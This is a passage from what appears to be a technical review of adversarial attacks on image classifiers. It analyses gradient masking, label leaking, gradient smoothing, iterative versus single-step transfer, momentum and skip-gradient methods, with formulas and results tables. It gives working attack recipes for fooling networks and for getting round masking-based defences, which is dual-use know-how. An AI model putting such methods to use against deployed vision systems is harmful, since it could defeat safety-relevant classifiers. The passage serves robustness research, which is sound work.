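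*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) offers a different explanation. Its experiments showed the same rise in accuracy even when the attack did not use the true label. The paper argues that leaking is a natural result of training on single-step images, because after such training a step along the gradient can lower the loss. To first order, a network's own FGSM step always raises its loss by ε‖g‖₁, so the loss can fall only if the slope changes direction within the length of the step. A network could both recognise the pattern and have a strongly curved loss, so the two explanations are compatible.

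Label leaking should not affect the transfer rates of ordinary ResNets, GoogLeNets or DenseNets, which never see FGSM images during training.

### How the training distorts the gradient

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) explained why training on single-step images fails as a defence. This training lowers the network's loss at the point where the step lands. The network can achieve this by becoming robust to every small change, or by bending its loss surface close to each photograph so that the gradient there points away from the dangerous directions. Both solutions give the same low training loss, but the second is easier to reach.

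Several measurements on Inception-v3 fit this account. A single step reached about 19 per cent of an iterative attack's loss on the ordinary network, but only 7 per cent on the trained one. The average cosine similarity between the changes made by the two attacks fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average length of the gradient rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss had not simply become flat, and by gradient size alone the trained network should have been easier to fool.

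Tramèr and colleagues then tested the images made using each network on the others. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 photographs that each target misclassified after a least-likely-class step of about 16 grey levels. IR stands for Inception-ResNet-v2, and a plus sign marks a network trained on its own single-step images.

| Source | Inception-v4 | Inception-v3 | Inception-v3+ | IR | IR+ |
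|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 60.2 | 43.8 | 36.3 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| Inception-v3 | 39.2 | 69.6 | 35.6 | 38.0 | 30.3 |
| Inception-v3+ | 31.1 | 36.4 | 26.6 | 30.8 | 25.7 |
| IR | 36.6 | 42.1 | 35.2 | 50.7 | 30.6 |
| IR+ | 30.9 | 35.1 | 35.9 | 31.9 | 21.4 |

An ordinary network is easiest to fool with images made using its own gradient, but the two adversarially trained networks are easier to fool with images made using another network's gradient. Inception-v3+ misclassified 26.6 per cent of the images made using its own gradient and about 36 per cent of those made using each of the other networks.

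The training did provide some protection, but much less than the own-gradient test suggests. Both versions of Inception-v3 misclassify 22.0 per cent of unaltered photographs. An own-gradient attack adds 47.6 percentage points to the ordinary network's error but only 4.6 to the trained network's, a reduction of about nine tenths. Attack images made on Inception-v4 add 21.8 and 14.3 points respectively, a reduction of only about a third.

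Masking also makes a network a weaker source of transferable attacks. Images from Inception-v3+ fooled Inception-v4 31.1 per cent of the time, compared with 39.2 per cent for images from the ordinary Inception-v3. Training has therefore made the network's gradient a worse guide to other networks' weaknesses as well as its own, rather than only teaching the network to recognise one attack.

### A random step before the gradient step

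If the loss surface is distorted only close to the photograph, an attacker can move away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues changed every pixel value by α in a random direction and used the rest of the allowance for a gradient step:

x₁ = x + α · sign(random noise)

x' = x₁ + (ε − α) · sign(∇J(x₁, y))

They set α to half of ε and again used the least-likely-class version for the gradient step. The table compares this attack with one gradient step and with two, all limited to a total change of about 16 grey levels.

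| Attack | Inception-v4 | Inception-v3 | Inception-v3+ | IR | IR+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 60.2 | 69.6 | 26.6 | 50.7 | 21.4 |
| Random step, then gradient step | 70.5 | 80.0 | 64.8 | 56.3 | 37.5 |
| Two gradient steps | 78.5 | 86.3 | 58.3 | 69.9 | 41.6 |

Taking a random step before the gradient step raised the error of Inception-v3+ from 26.6 to 64.8 per cent. This worked better than using the gradient for both steps, so at the original photograph this network's gradient was a worse choice of direction than a random one.

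The random step also made ordinary networks easier to fool, by 6 to 10 points, although only half of the change to each image now followed a gradient. Their loss surfaces must be somewhat rough near the photographs too. But the random step made the images transfer less well to other networks, perhaps because it uses half of the permitted change on a pattern that has little effect on those networks.

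### Training on other networks' images

A network can weaken an attack during training only if the attack comes from its own gradient. Tramèr and colleagues therefore also trained on adversarial images made on other networks with fixed weights, a method they called ensemble adversarial training. For each batch, they randomly chose either the network being trained or one of the fixed networks as the source of the adversarial images. The table shows error rates for Inception-v3. The last column gives the error rate under the most damaging of 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in training.

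| Adversarial images in training | Unaltered photographs | Own gradient, one step | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 | 69.6 | 51.2 |
| Its own | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
| Its own and two other networks' | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Its own and three other networks' | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |

Testing the three defended networks with FGSM on their own gradients ranks their robustness to transferred images in exactly the reverse order. The network that looks easiest to fool in this test is the hardest to fool with transferred images. Its gradient had largely recovered, since a single step again reached 18 per cent of the loss found by an iterative attack. It was still vulnerable to an attacker who has its weights, because iterative attacks using its own gradient fooled it about as often as before.

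### Five signs of masking

An attacker who has a network's weights can do everything that a less informed attacker can, and more. If a weaker attack does better, the gradient is probably at fault. On this basis, Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking:

- A single-step attack fools the network more often than an iterative one.
- Images transferred from other networks fool it more often than images made with its own gradient.
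- An attack that may change the image without limit still fails on some images.
- Random search finds adversarial images where gradient attacks find none.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" lists signs of gradient masking but warns that they may not identify every case. The paper examined nine defences published at a 2018 conference and found that seven depended on masking built into their design, through operations without a usable derivative, random changes to the input, or computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. Attacks that replaced or repaired the gradient defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

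Inception-v3+ was not designed to mask its gradients, and it shows only some of the signs of masking. Adversarial images transferred from other networks fool it more often than images made with its own gradients. But iterative attacks still fool it much more often than single-step ones, so a tester who compared only iterative and single-step attacks would have missed the masking.

Ordinary networks can also show some signs of gradient masking if the test uses a weak attack. In Kurakin and colleagues' results, doubling a single step from 8 to 16 grey levels raised an ordinary Inception-v3's accuracy from 27.2 to 29.5 per cent. The gradient at the original photograph is a poor guide over such a distance, so a larger step may not help the attack. The choice of loss also matters. At 16 grey levels, an iterative attack reduced the same kind of network's accuracy to 25.9 per cent when it raised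 the loss for the true class, and to 0.7 per cent when it aimed for the least likely class. A tester who ran only the first of these attacks might have concluded that the network was robust on about a quarter of the photographs.

Rounding can also mask gradients. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained undefended networks to tell filled bubbles on ballot papers from empty ones. For one ResNet-20, the gradient was exactly zero on all 1,000 bubbles tested. The gradient of the usual loss with respect to the class scores is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones. One image had scores of 49.2 and −48.6, which made the probability of the wrong class so small that the computer rounded it to zero. The predicted probabilities then equalled the correct ones exactly, so the gradient at the pixels was zero. Mahmood and colleagues restored the gradient by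 attacking the difference between the scores instead of the loss.

If the gradient is exactly zero, it has no signs for FGSM to use, so the attack leaves the image unchanged. This is unlikely to matter much on ImageNet, where networks rarely predict with enough confidence to produce a zero gradient.

Researchers still use these signs. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, treats transferred attacks being stronger than own-gradient attacks as the main sign of masking. Transferred attacks had no effect on the detector, while own-gradient attacks had a strong effect, so the paper concludes that masking did not cause its results. That inference is weak unless the same transferred images are known to fool similar detectors, since transferred attacks would also fail if the source model were poor. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, describes work on masking as still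 evolving, with no single procedure for all types of system.

### Does DenseNet have a masked gradient?

DenseNet-161 had the lowest FGSM error of the three networks Sen and Dasgupta attacked. If its gradient were masked, that error would be a poor measure of how easily the network can be fooled.

Iterative attacks defeat DenseNets as readily as other networks. Su and colleagues included DenseNet-121, DenseNet-169 and DenseNet-161 among their 18 networks. On all three DenseNets, both I-FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a change with a small Euclidean length, produced a chosen wrong label for nearly every image. DenseNet-161's absence from the frontier of accuracy and robustness implies that it did not need larger changes than ResNet-152.

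These results rule out a gradient that is useless everywhere, but not one that is misleading only at the original photograph. Inception-v3+ has a gradient of the second kind, and iterative attacks defeat it too. Transferred images provide a better test. In Wu, Zhu and colleagues' comparison, a step of 15 grey levels using the most effective source network's gradient fooled DenseNet-161 on 38.5 per cent of photographs. In Sen and Dasgupta's test, a step of little more than one grey level using DenseNet-161's own gradient produced an error above 90 per cent. The photographs differed, but the gap is far too wide for that to matter. DenseNet-201 likewise misclassified more than twice as many images made with its own gradient as images made with ResNet-152's at the same step size.

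Masking therefore does not explain DenseNet-161's low FGSM errors. Its error levels off and falls slightly at the largest step, which resembles the fifth sign, but the errors of ResNet-34 and GoogLeNet level off in the same way.

### Noise in an ordinary network's gradient

Wu, Zhu and colleagues proposed that noise in the gradient limits transfer between ordinary networks. Accurate networks have learned roughly the same task, so their losses should have a similar large-scale shape. Each network's loss also has small fluctuations of its own, so the gradient at any one point combines the broad slope that the networks share with noise from these fluctuations.

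To reduce the ripples, they averaged the gradient over many noisy copies of the photograph:

G(x) = (1/m) · Σ ∇J(x + ξᵢ), for i = 1 to m

Each ξᵢ is fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, usually 15 grey levels. The attack then takes a single step, ε · sign(G), from the original photograph, so the noise affects only the step's direction.

A simple model shows how much this could help. Suppose that each copy's gradient is a shared part s plus a noisy part n, and that n is independent between copies and unrelated to the target's gradient. Averaging m copies leaves s unchanged and divides the squared length of n by m. The cosine with the target's gradient therefore grows by a factor of

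√[(‖s‖² + ‖n‖²) / (‖s‖² + ‖n‖²/m)]

If noise makes up three quarters of the squared length, 20 copies raise the cosine by a factor of 1.87, and the factor cannot exceed 2 however many copies are used. FGSM should benefit further because noise most easily reverses the sign at pixels where the shared part is small, and FGSM gives those pixels full weight.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues measured the cosine on 5,000 photographs and found that it increased steadily with the number of copies, both for a pair of batch-normalised VGG networks and for DenseNet-121 with a VGG target. In a later version of the study, *Towards Understanding and Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Wu and Zhu (2020) report that the gain in transfer levels off after about 30 copies, as the model would predict. They also found that a σ of about 15 works better than very small or very large values. With too little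 noise the copies stay on the same ripple, and with too much the average no longer describes the surroundings of the photograph.

The team also split the gradient of ResNet-34 into the smoothed direction and the remainder at right angles to it. On a photograph of a table lamp, a small change along either direction fooled ResNet-34. The smoothed direction also easily fooled DenseNet-121, but that network kept the correct label even after a large change along the remainder. Wu and Zhu found the same pattern with other networks.

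This experiment shows how noise differs from the masking in Inception-v3+. The noisy part of ResNet-34's gradient points to a real weakness of ResNet-34, so an attack that uses the network's own gradient loses little by following it. Wu, Zhu and colleagues nevertheless describe their finding as gradient masking in normally trained networks. The improvement Tramèr and colleagues got from a random step gives this description some support, but the gain was only 6 to 10 points for ordinary networks, compared with 38 for Inception-v3+.

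### How much smoothing improves transfer

Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image can only uncover a direction that two networks already share. On CIFAR-10, with a single step of 10 grey levels and 100 noisy copies, this smoothing raised the rate at which images made on ResNet-20 fooled a DenseNet from 71.6 to 90.0 per cent. In the opposite direction, the rate rose from 72.0 to 90.5 per cent. Images made on LeNet, which had an accuracy of only 76.9 per cent, fooled the other two networks about 29 per cent of the time with or without smoothing.

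The single-step results on ImageNet use 20 copies and a step of 15 grey levels. Rows are targets and columns are sources. Each cell gives the transfer rate in per cent, first for ordinary FGSM and then for the smoothed version. Both VGG networks have batch normalisation.

| Target | From DenseNet-121 | From ResNet-152 | From ResNet-34 | From VGG-13 | From VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | – | 39.2 / 67.2 | 46.3 / 71.1 | 23.0 / 48.4 | 28.1 / 58.8 |
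| ResNet-152 | 34.4 / 66.7 | – | 38.4 / 66.4 | 16.0 / 34.4 | 18.7 / 46.4 |
| ResNet-34 | 46.2 / 74.5 | 45.4 / 71.3 | – | 28.0 / 53.2 | 31.5 / 62.3 |
| VGG-13 | 53.0 / 72.5 | 43.3 / 62.4 | 54.4 / 70.5 | – | 62.2 / 87.1 |
| VGG-19 | 44.9 / 71.4 | 36.8 / 61.5 | 46.7 / 68.8 | 54.2 / 84.6 | – |

Smoothing the gradient increased transfer for every pair of networks, raising the average rate from 39.5 to 65.0 per cent. Erratic gradients are therefore a major reason single-step attacks often fail to transfer.

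Gradient noise is a much weaker explanation of why transfer is *uneven*. Smoothing the gradients increased transfer by a similar average amount for all five sources, from 23 points for ResNet-34 to 28 or 29 for VGG-19. Transfer from VGG networks to the others averaged 22 points lower than transfer in the opposite direction without smoothing, and 17 points lower with it.

With ordinary FGSM, transfer between DenseNet-121 and VGG-13 differed by 30.0 points depending on the direction (53.0 against 23.0), and smoothing reduced this gap to 24.1. All of the remaining gap comes from VGG-13 being the weaker source. In attacks on the two ResNets, DenseNet-121 led VGG-13 by about 18 points without smoothing and 27 points with it. Against images made on the ResNets, VGG-13 was about 6 points easier to fool than DenseNet-121 without smoothing, but slightly harder with it. Even with smoothing, VGG-13's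 images fooled ResNet-152 only 34.4 per cent of the time, the same rate that DenseNet-121 achieved without smoothing.

Wu, Zhu and colleagues found a similar result with an iterative attack. They allowed 100 gradient computations per photograph, either as 100 ordinary steps or as five smoothed steps with 20 copies each. This was a fairer comparison than the single-step test, in which smoothed FGSM used 20 gradients and ordinary FGSM used one. Smoothing raised the transfer rate from 24.1 to 49.2 per cent for attacks built on VGG-13 and tested on DenseNet-121, and from 62.2 to 82.2 per cent in the opposite direction. The gap between the two directions narrowed only from 38 points to 33.

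Some of the improvement may also come from averaging the slope over the whole region that the step crosses. The noisy copies typically differ from the photograph by about 15 grey levels per pixel value, the same distance as the step, so their average gradient would be a better guide than the gradient at the photograph itself even if the loss curved smoothly. Wu, Zhu and colleagues' comparison does not separate this benefit from that of removing ripples, so the gain of 25 points is an upper estimate of the effect of gradient noise.

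The ImageNet test included neither GoogLeNet nor a VGG without batch normalisation, so noise could still matter more for those networks. GoogLeNet is a plausible candidate because it improved much more than VGG-16 as a source of transferable attacks when Liu and colleagues stepped along the gradient itself instead of its signs. Noise in GoogLeNet's smaller gradient values could produce that difference, but nobody appears to have repeated the smoothing test on this network.

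## One step compared with many steps

Iterative attacks fool the source network more reliably than FGSM does. Early ImageNet experiments suggested that iterative attacks transfer worse than FGSM, but later experiments found that they transfer better between most pairs of networks.

### The early claim

Kurakin and colleagues compared transfer between four networks: two copies of Inception-v3 trained from different random starting points, an Inception-v3 with a different activation function, and Inception-v4. Every attack could change a pixel value by up to 16 grey levels, and the iterative attacks took 20 steps of one grey level. The table shows their average results in per cent.

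| Attack | Source misclassifies | Target misclassifies, all images | Target misclassifies, images that fooled the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 66 | 51 | 54 |
| Iterative, away from the true label | 76 | 46 | 39 |
| Iterative, towards the least likely label | 100 | 31 | 12 |

"Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" concluded that single-step attacks are the best choice against an unknown network. It suggested, without testing this, that iterative attacks may transfer less well because they overfit to the source network's weights.

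The last column exaggerates FGSM's lead because FGSM fooled the source on fewer images, and these were probably the easiest to attack on any network. When all images are counted, its lead over the first iterative attack shrinks from 15 points to 5, and it almost disappears between the two copies of Inception-v3 (52 against 51 per cent). But the choice of images cannot explain the whole lead, because FGSM is still clearly ahead on the top-5 measure when all images are counted (26 against 17 per cent).

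The first iterative attack was also unusually weak. Its source model still classified about a quarter of the attacked images correctly, whereas a ten-step attack with the same perturbation limit in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) fooled Inception-v3 on every image. The second iterative attack aimed for a particular label, which makes transfer harder regardless of the number of steps.

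I-FGSM, the stronger iterative attack, transferred slightly worse than FGSM. Dong and colleagues tested Inception-v3, Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet-v2 and ResNet-152 on 1,000 photographs that all four classified correctly. On average, the other networks misclassified 28.6 per cent of FGSM's images and 24.2 per cent of I-FGSM's. FGSM transferred better in ten of the 12 pairs of source and target networks. Su and colleagues also found that FGSM transferred as well as or better than I-FGSM across 18 networks, and that I-FGSM transferred better with fewer steps.

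### Pairs that favour many steps

Wu, Zhu and colleagues found that five-step attacks transferred better than single-step attacks on 22 of 30 network pairs. The table gives their average transfer rates, in per cent, for ResNets, DenseNets and batch-normalised VGGs, grouped by family.

| Source and target | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| VGG to the other VGG | 60 | 91 |
| DenseNet to the other DenseNet | 41 | 76 |
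| ResNet to the other ResNet | 43 | 50 |
| DenseNet to ResNet | 41 | 56 |
| DenseNet to VGG | 45 | 57 |
| ResNet to DenseNet | 33 | 44 |
| ResNet to VGG | 42 | 48 |
| VGG to ResNet | 25 | 19 |
| VGG to DenseNet | 17 | 14 |

The largest gains are within the DenseNet and VGG families. With DenseNet-121 as the source and DenseNet-161 as the target, for example, the rate rose from 38.5 per cent with one step to 73.6 per cent with many. One step did better on eight pairs, all with a VGG source and a ResNet or DenseNet target. With VGG-13 as the source and DenseNet-121 as the target, the rate fell from 19.1 per cent with one step to 15.9 per cent with many. The 19.1 per cent figure is for FGSM, although the paper's text presents it as iterative.

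Taking more steps makes transfer more uneven. With one step, attacks from the ResNets and DenseNets on VGG succeeded 22 percentage points more often than attacks from VGG on them. With five steps, the gap was 36 points.

### How repeated steps fit the source

*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) expresses the overfitting explanation mathematically. It finds that an attack of m steps of length α puts more weight than a single step of length αm on directions in which the source model's loss curves upwards most strongly.

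A simplified calculation, for steps along the gradient itself, shows why. Moving the image by δ changes the gradient from g to approximately g + Hδ, where H (the Hessian) is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Consider a direction in which H multiplies any movement by a number λ, and let γ be the part of g along that direction. A single step moves the image by αmγ in this direction. With m steps, each movement changes the gradient that guides the next, and the total is

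γ · ((1 + αλ)^m − 1) / λ

With ten steps, the image moves 1.6 times as far as with one step when αλ = 0.1, but only 0.65 times as far when αλ = −0.1. Repeated steps therefore move the image further in directions where the source's loss rises at an increasing rate. This helps the attack transfer if the target's loss has the same curvature. Otherwise, the attack uses part of the permitted change to follow curvature specific to the source.

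This would explain why taking more steps made VGG's images fool the other VGG network much more often but other networks less often. The 2022 paper takes the finding that many-step attacks usually transfer worse from earlier work, so its explanation is not independent evidence for that finding. A shared design does not guarantee a gain, since extra steps did not improve transfer between Kurakin and colleagues' two copies of Inception-v3.

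### Equal limits and equal average change

Under the same limit on pixel changes, an iterative attack usually changes the image less than FGSM does, because the gradient's sign at a pixel can reverse between steps. With ten steps of 1.6 grey levels, a pixel value changes by the full limit of 16 only if all ten signs are the same. If the signs were random, the root mean square change would be 16/√10, or about 5 grey levels. The true figure should lie between 5 and 16, so part of FGSM's advantage may come from making a larger change.

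Liu and colleagues removed most of this difference by giving three attacks nearly the same root mean square change, about 23 grey levels. The attacks were FGSM, a single step along the gradient itself, and 100 steps that raised the loss using Adam, a standard method for training networks. The table gives average success rates for their five networks, in per cent.

| Attack | On the source | On other networks | On other networks, from GoogLeNet |
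|---|---|---|---|
| One step along the signs (FGSM) | 92.6 | 73.5 | 62.0 |
| One step along the gradient itself | 97.0 | 82.5 | 78.5 |
| 100 steps with Adam | 100 | 79.7 | 67.5 |

The 100-step attack transferred better than FGSM from every source. It did slightly worse on average than a single step along the gradient itself, but nearly all of that difference came from GoogLeNet. For the other four sources, the two attacks differed by at most two points. GoogLeNet may be unusually prone to overfitting, although 100 photographs are too few to be sure.

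Whether FGSM or a step along the gradient itself is the stronger single-step attack depends on which norm, or measure of size, the researcher holds equal. For the same root mean square change ε, FGSM raises the source's loss by about ε‖g‖₁ and the gradient step raises it by about ε√d‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient and d is the number of pixel values. The gradient step's increase is always at least as large as FGSM's. If the gradient values follow a bell curve, FGSM's increase is about 80 per cent of the gradient step's.

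If both attacks instead have the same limit on the largest change to any pixel value, the gradient step must be scaled down until its largest change fits. If the gradient's 150,528 values follow a bell curve, the largest is typically about 4.5 times their root mean square, so the step's root-mean-square change is less than a quarter of FGSM's and its effect on the source model's loss is less than a third. To first order, FGSM is the best single step under this limit, and the gradient step is the best under a limit on root-mean-square change.

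An attack also needs a larger change to transfer than to fool its source. When Liu and colleagues ran the Adam attack with changes of 1.2 to 1.6 grey levels, it fooled the source every time but the other networks only 8 per cent of the time. When Kurakin and colleagues raised ε from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the source rose by less than 1 per cent, while the number that also fooled the target rose by more than 20 per cent.

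### Step size and number of steps

The experiments also differ in how many steps in the same direction it takes for a pixel value to reach the limit (fifth column of the table).

| Experiment | ε (grey levels) | Steps | Size of each step | Steps needed to reach ε | Better transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues | 16 | 20 | 1 | 16 | One step |
| Dong and colleagues | 16 | 10 | 1.6 | 10 | One step, on 10 of 12 pairs |
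| Su and colleagues | 26 to 77 | Several | ε divided by the number of steps | All | One step, or equal |
| Wu, Zhu and colleagues | 15 | 5 | 5 | 3 | Five steps, on 22 of 30 pairs |
| Wu, Zhu and colleagues | 15 | 100 | 1 | 15 | 100 steps, on 14 of 20 pairs |

Attacks with many steps did better in the two experiments that used considerably more steps than needed. However, Kurakin et al. and Dong et al. mostly tested Inception networks, while Wu, Zhu et al. tested ResNets, DenseNets and VGGs. No experiment here varies step size and network type separately, so either could explain the pattern.

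Step size also complicates the finding that fewer steps transfer better. Su and colleagues set the step size to ε divided by the number of steps. Dong and colleagues did the same, and found that I-FGSM's transfer declined gradually between one step and ten. With this rule, adding steps also makes it harder for a pixel to change by the full ε, so the decline could come from overfitting, a smaller overall change, or both. Wu, Zhu and colleagues used 100 steps, which together were long enough to change a pixel by the full ε. Their images from DenseNet-121 and ResNet-152 transferred better to every target than FGSM images did, so using many steps does not necessarily harm transfer.

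Two other experiments give better evidence of overfitting. Wu, Zhu and colleagues also tried attacks that aimed for a chosen label, with a limit of 20 grey levels and several networks as the combined source. With steps of 5 grey levels, attacks with many steps transferred worse than attacks with few, even though a pixel value could reach the limit in four steps. Steps of about 15 grey levels worked best, and the researchers suggest that these stop the attack from settling on a solution specific to the source.

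Dong and colleagues held out each of four networks in turn, attacked the other three together by averaging their class scores, and tested the images on the one held out. I-FGSM beat FGSM on all four targets, with an average success rate of 58 per cent against 40 per cent for FGSM. The perturbation limit, number of steps and step size were the same as in their single-source test, where I-FGSM had done worse than FGSM. The overfitting explanation predicts this reversal, because a change that must raise the loss of three networks together cannot rely as much on the peculiarities of one.

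### Momentum

Dong and colleagues' main proposal was to add momentum, so that each step follows a running total of the gradients instead of only the latest one:

g_{t+1} = μ · g_t + ∇J(x_t) / ‖∇J(x_t)‖₁

x_{t+1} = x_t + α · sign(g_{t+1})

Dividing by the L1 norm gives each gradient the same weight in the total, and μ controls how quickly earlier gradients fade. With μ = 0, the attack is I-FGSM. The attack transferred best with μ at about 1, and at μ = 1 earlier gradients do not fade.

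Dong and colleagues found that adding momentum raised average transfer between their four ordinary networks to 52.4 per cent, well above both FGSM and I-FGSM, while the attack still fooled the source network nearly every time. Transfer stayed high as the number of steps increased. They think steadier steps help the attack escape small regions where only the source makes an error, such as the hole Liu and colleagues found in the region VGG-16 classifies correctly. They confirmed that successive steps pointed in more similar directions with momentum. They noted that steadier steps also produce a larger overall change, which could itself improve transfer, and their experiments do not separate the two effects.

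Momentum does little to make transfer more even. In tests by Wu, Zhu and colleagues, images made with momentum on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 68.7 per cent of the time, compared with 28.4 per cent in the opposite direction. This 40-point gap is close to the 43 points for five ordinary steps and well above the 28.5 points for FGSM. Momentum did raise the success rate from VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 above FGSM's 19.1 per cent, so the single-step attack no longer did better in that direction.

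### Flat regions of the loss

Many recent attacks look for a flat maximum, a region where the source's loss stays high when the image changes slightly. An image on a narrow peak may fool only the source, because another network's peak is likely to be in a slightly different place. A broad peak is more likely to overlap with a region of high loss in the target. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) points out that the loss must be high as well as flat. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025) criticises earlier methods for relying too much on flatness at individual nearby points, and instead tracks changes in the overall direction of the attack.

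*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem, in which the loss is flat close to the image but changes sharply just beyond. Its attack combines two measures of flatness: how much the loss varies nearby and how large the gradient becomes there. With ten steps and a limit of 16 grey levels, images made on ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121 in 95.1 per cent of cases, a batch-normalised VGG-19 in 97.9 per cent and Inception-v3 in 89.5 per cent. The results include six other iterative attacks but no FGSM baseline.

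Flatness probably does not account for most of this success. With the published settings, the flatness term has a weight of about 0.003, and the rest of each update is a sum of gradients at four nearby points. The attack repeats this for 20 random starting points at each of ten steps, which takes 800 gradient computations per image, compared with one for FGSM. A simpler version with momentum and 20 random neighbours, but no flatness term, fooled ResNet-50 with 79.9 per cent of images made on Inception-v3, compared with 90.1 per cent for the full attack. Much of the benefit may therefore come from averaging gradients, which also improves single-step transfer.

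The attack works about equally well in both directions between Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, with success rates of 89.9 and 89.5 per cent in the main results. Rates this high limit how large the gap between directions could be. These experiments also used VGG and DenseNet only as targets, so they do not test the pairs with the most uneven transfer.

The 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues included FGSM. With ResNet-50 as the source, I-FGSM transferred worst of all the gradient-based attacks, and two flat-region methods ranked first and second. When all the attacks ran under the same conditions, several newer ones failed to beat VMI-FGSM, an older method that adds a correction for gradient variation to momentum.

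## Skip connections and dense connections

A network's layout determines which routes the gradient can take from the loss back to the pixels. In VGG every route crosses every layer, while ResNet, DenseNet and GoogLeNet also have shorter ones. Several groups have improved transfer by giving the shorter routes more weight. Wu, Wang and colleagues concluded that skip connections themselves make it easier to produce transferable adversarial images, but this separate claim has much weaker support.

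### Paths through a network

A residual block, z₁ = z₀ + f₁(z₀), multiplies the gradient by 1 + f₁′, where f₁ is the block's convolutional part, or module, and the 1 comes from the shortcut. For three blocks in a row, the chain rule gives

∂J/∂z₀ = ∂J/∂z₃ · (1 + f₃′)(1 + f₂′)(1 + f₁′)

and the brackets multiply out to

1 + f₁′ + f₂′ + f₃′ + f₃′f₂′ + f₃′f₁′ + f₂′f₁′ + f₃′f₂′f₁′

Each of the eight terms is one path. The first runs through shortcuts only, and the last crosses all three modules. Without shortcuts, only the last term would remain. A network with L blocks has 2^L paths, so ResNet-50, with 16 blocks, has 65,536. About four fifths of them cross between 6 and 10 modules. (The expansion is approximate for the 2015 design, whose shortcuts are not exact copies.)

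DenseNet's paths follow the same pattern, because its direct connections let the gradient skip any subset of the layers within a block. The six layers of DenseNet-121's first block give 2⁶, or 64, paths. Every path still crosses the transition layers between blocks.

GoogLeNet has many paths, but none are very short. Each path takes one of four branches in each of the nine modules, which gives 4⁹, or 262,144, paths. Two of the branches have one convolution each, and the other two have two each, so a path passes through 9 to 18 convolutions in these modules.

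### Giving the shortcuts more weight

Wu, Wang and colleagues first tested individual paths in the last three blocks of a ResNet-18. At each block, they sent the gradient back through either the shortcut or the module, and used the result in an iterative attack with a limit of 16 grey levels. Skipping the last two modules raised the success rate against VGG-19 from 52.5 to 62.1 per cent, and the path through all three modules gave the weakest attack. In a longer follow-up, *On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"*, however, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2024) note that success falls if the whole gradient goes through shortcuts, because too little information about the image remains.

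The Skip Gradient Method (SGM) applies this idea to the whole network. It leaves the forward pass unchanged and multiplies the gradient by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, each time it passes back through a module:

∂J/∂z_L · (1 + γf_L′) · … · (1 + γf₁′) · ∂z₀/∂x

The method scales a path that crosses k modules by γᵏ. With γ = 0.5, a path through eight modules keeps 1/256 of its strength, while the path through shortcuts alone keeps its full strength. The method needs no extra gradient computations.

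For single steps of 16 grey levels, Wu, Wang and colleagues used γ = 0.5 for ResNet-152 and 0.7 for DenseNet-201. They compared SGM with a translation-invariant attack (TI), which blurs the gradient before taking its signs to approximate averaging over slightly shifted copies of the image. The table shows how many percentage points each method added to plain FGSM's success rate.

| Target | SGM, from ResNet-152 | TI, from ResNet-152 | SGM, from DenseNet-201 | TI, from DenseNet-201 |
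|---|---|---|---|---|
| The source itself | +5.4 | −22.2 | +6.2 | −23.8 |
| The other source | +6.2 | −0.6 | +8.7 | −5.4 |
| VGG-19 | +5.6 | +7.7 | +7.1 | +4.5 |
| SENet-154 | +1.2 | −0.1 | +7.4 | −0.5 |
| Inception-v3 | +3.8 | +7.9 | +6.7 | +3.2 |
| Inception-v4 | +3.6 | +7.5 | +5.8 | +3.1 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | +2.7 | +0.7 | +5.8 | −3.5 |

SGM helped in every case, but the gains were modest, and those from ResNet-152 were about half as large as those from DenseNet-201. From ResNet-152, TI did better than SGM on VGG-19, Inception-v3 and Inception-v4. Wu, Wang and colleagues suggest that allowing for shifts, as TI does, helps more when the target's architecture is very different. SGM's smallest gain was on SENet-154, which has shortcuts, so the lack of shortcuts in those three targets cannot be what limits SGM. The published table gives exactly 47.54 ± 0.14 both for ResNet-152 against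 VGG-19 and for DenseNet-201 against ResNet-152, so one of these figures may be a copying error.

SGM's images also fooled the source more often than plain FGSM's. In a separate test on eight networks, this held except at steps below about two grey levels. For a tiny step, the signs of the true gradient are the best possible choice, so SGM can do better only where the gradient changes during the step. Part of its benefit may therefore come from a better estimate of the source's gradient over the whole step, as with averaging over noisy copies.

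### Why DenseNet-201 is the better source

Wu, Wang and colleagues attribute DenseNet-201's advantage to its skip connections, saying it has about 30 times as many as ResNet-152 for SGM to act on. That ratio is about right if every direct link between layers counts, since DenseNet-201 has roughly 1,800 and ResNet-152 has 50 shortcuts. But SGM applies γ to modules rather than individual links, and if each layer in a dense block counts as one module, DenseNet-201 has 98, only about twice as many as ResNet-152.

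The explanation also doesn't account for most of DenseNet-201's lead. On the five targets that the two sources share, DenseNet-201 led by 8.8 points with SGM, but it already led by 5.6 points with plain FGSM, which does not adjust any path.

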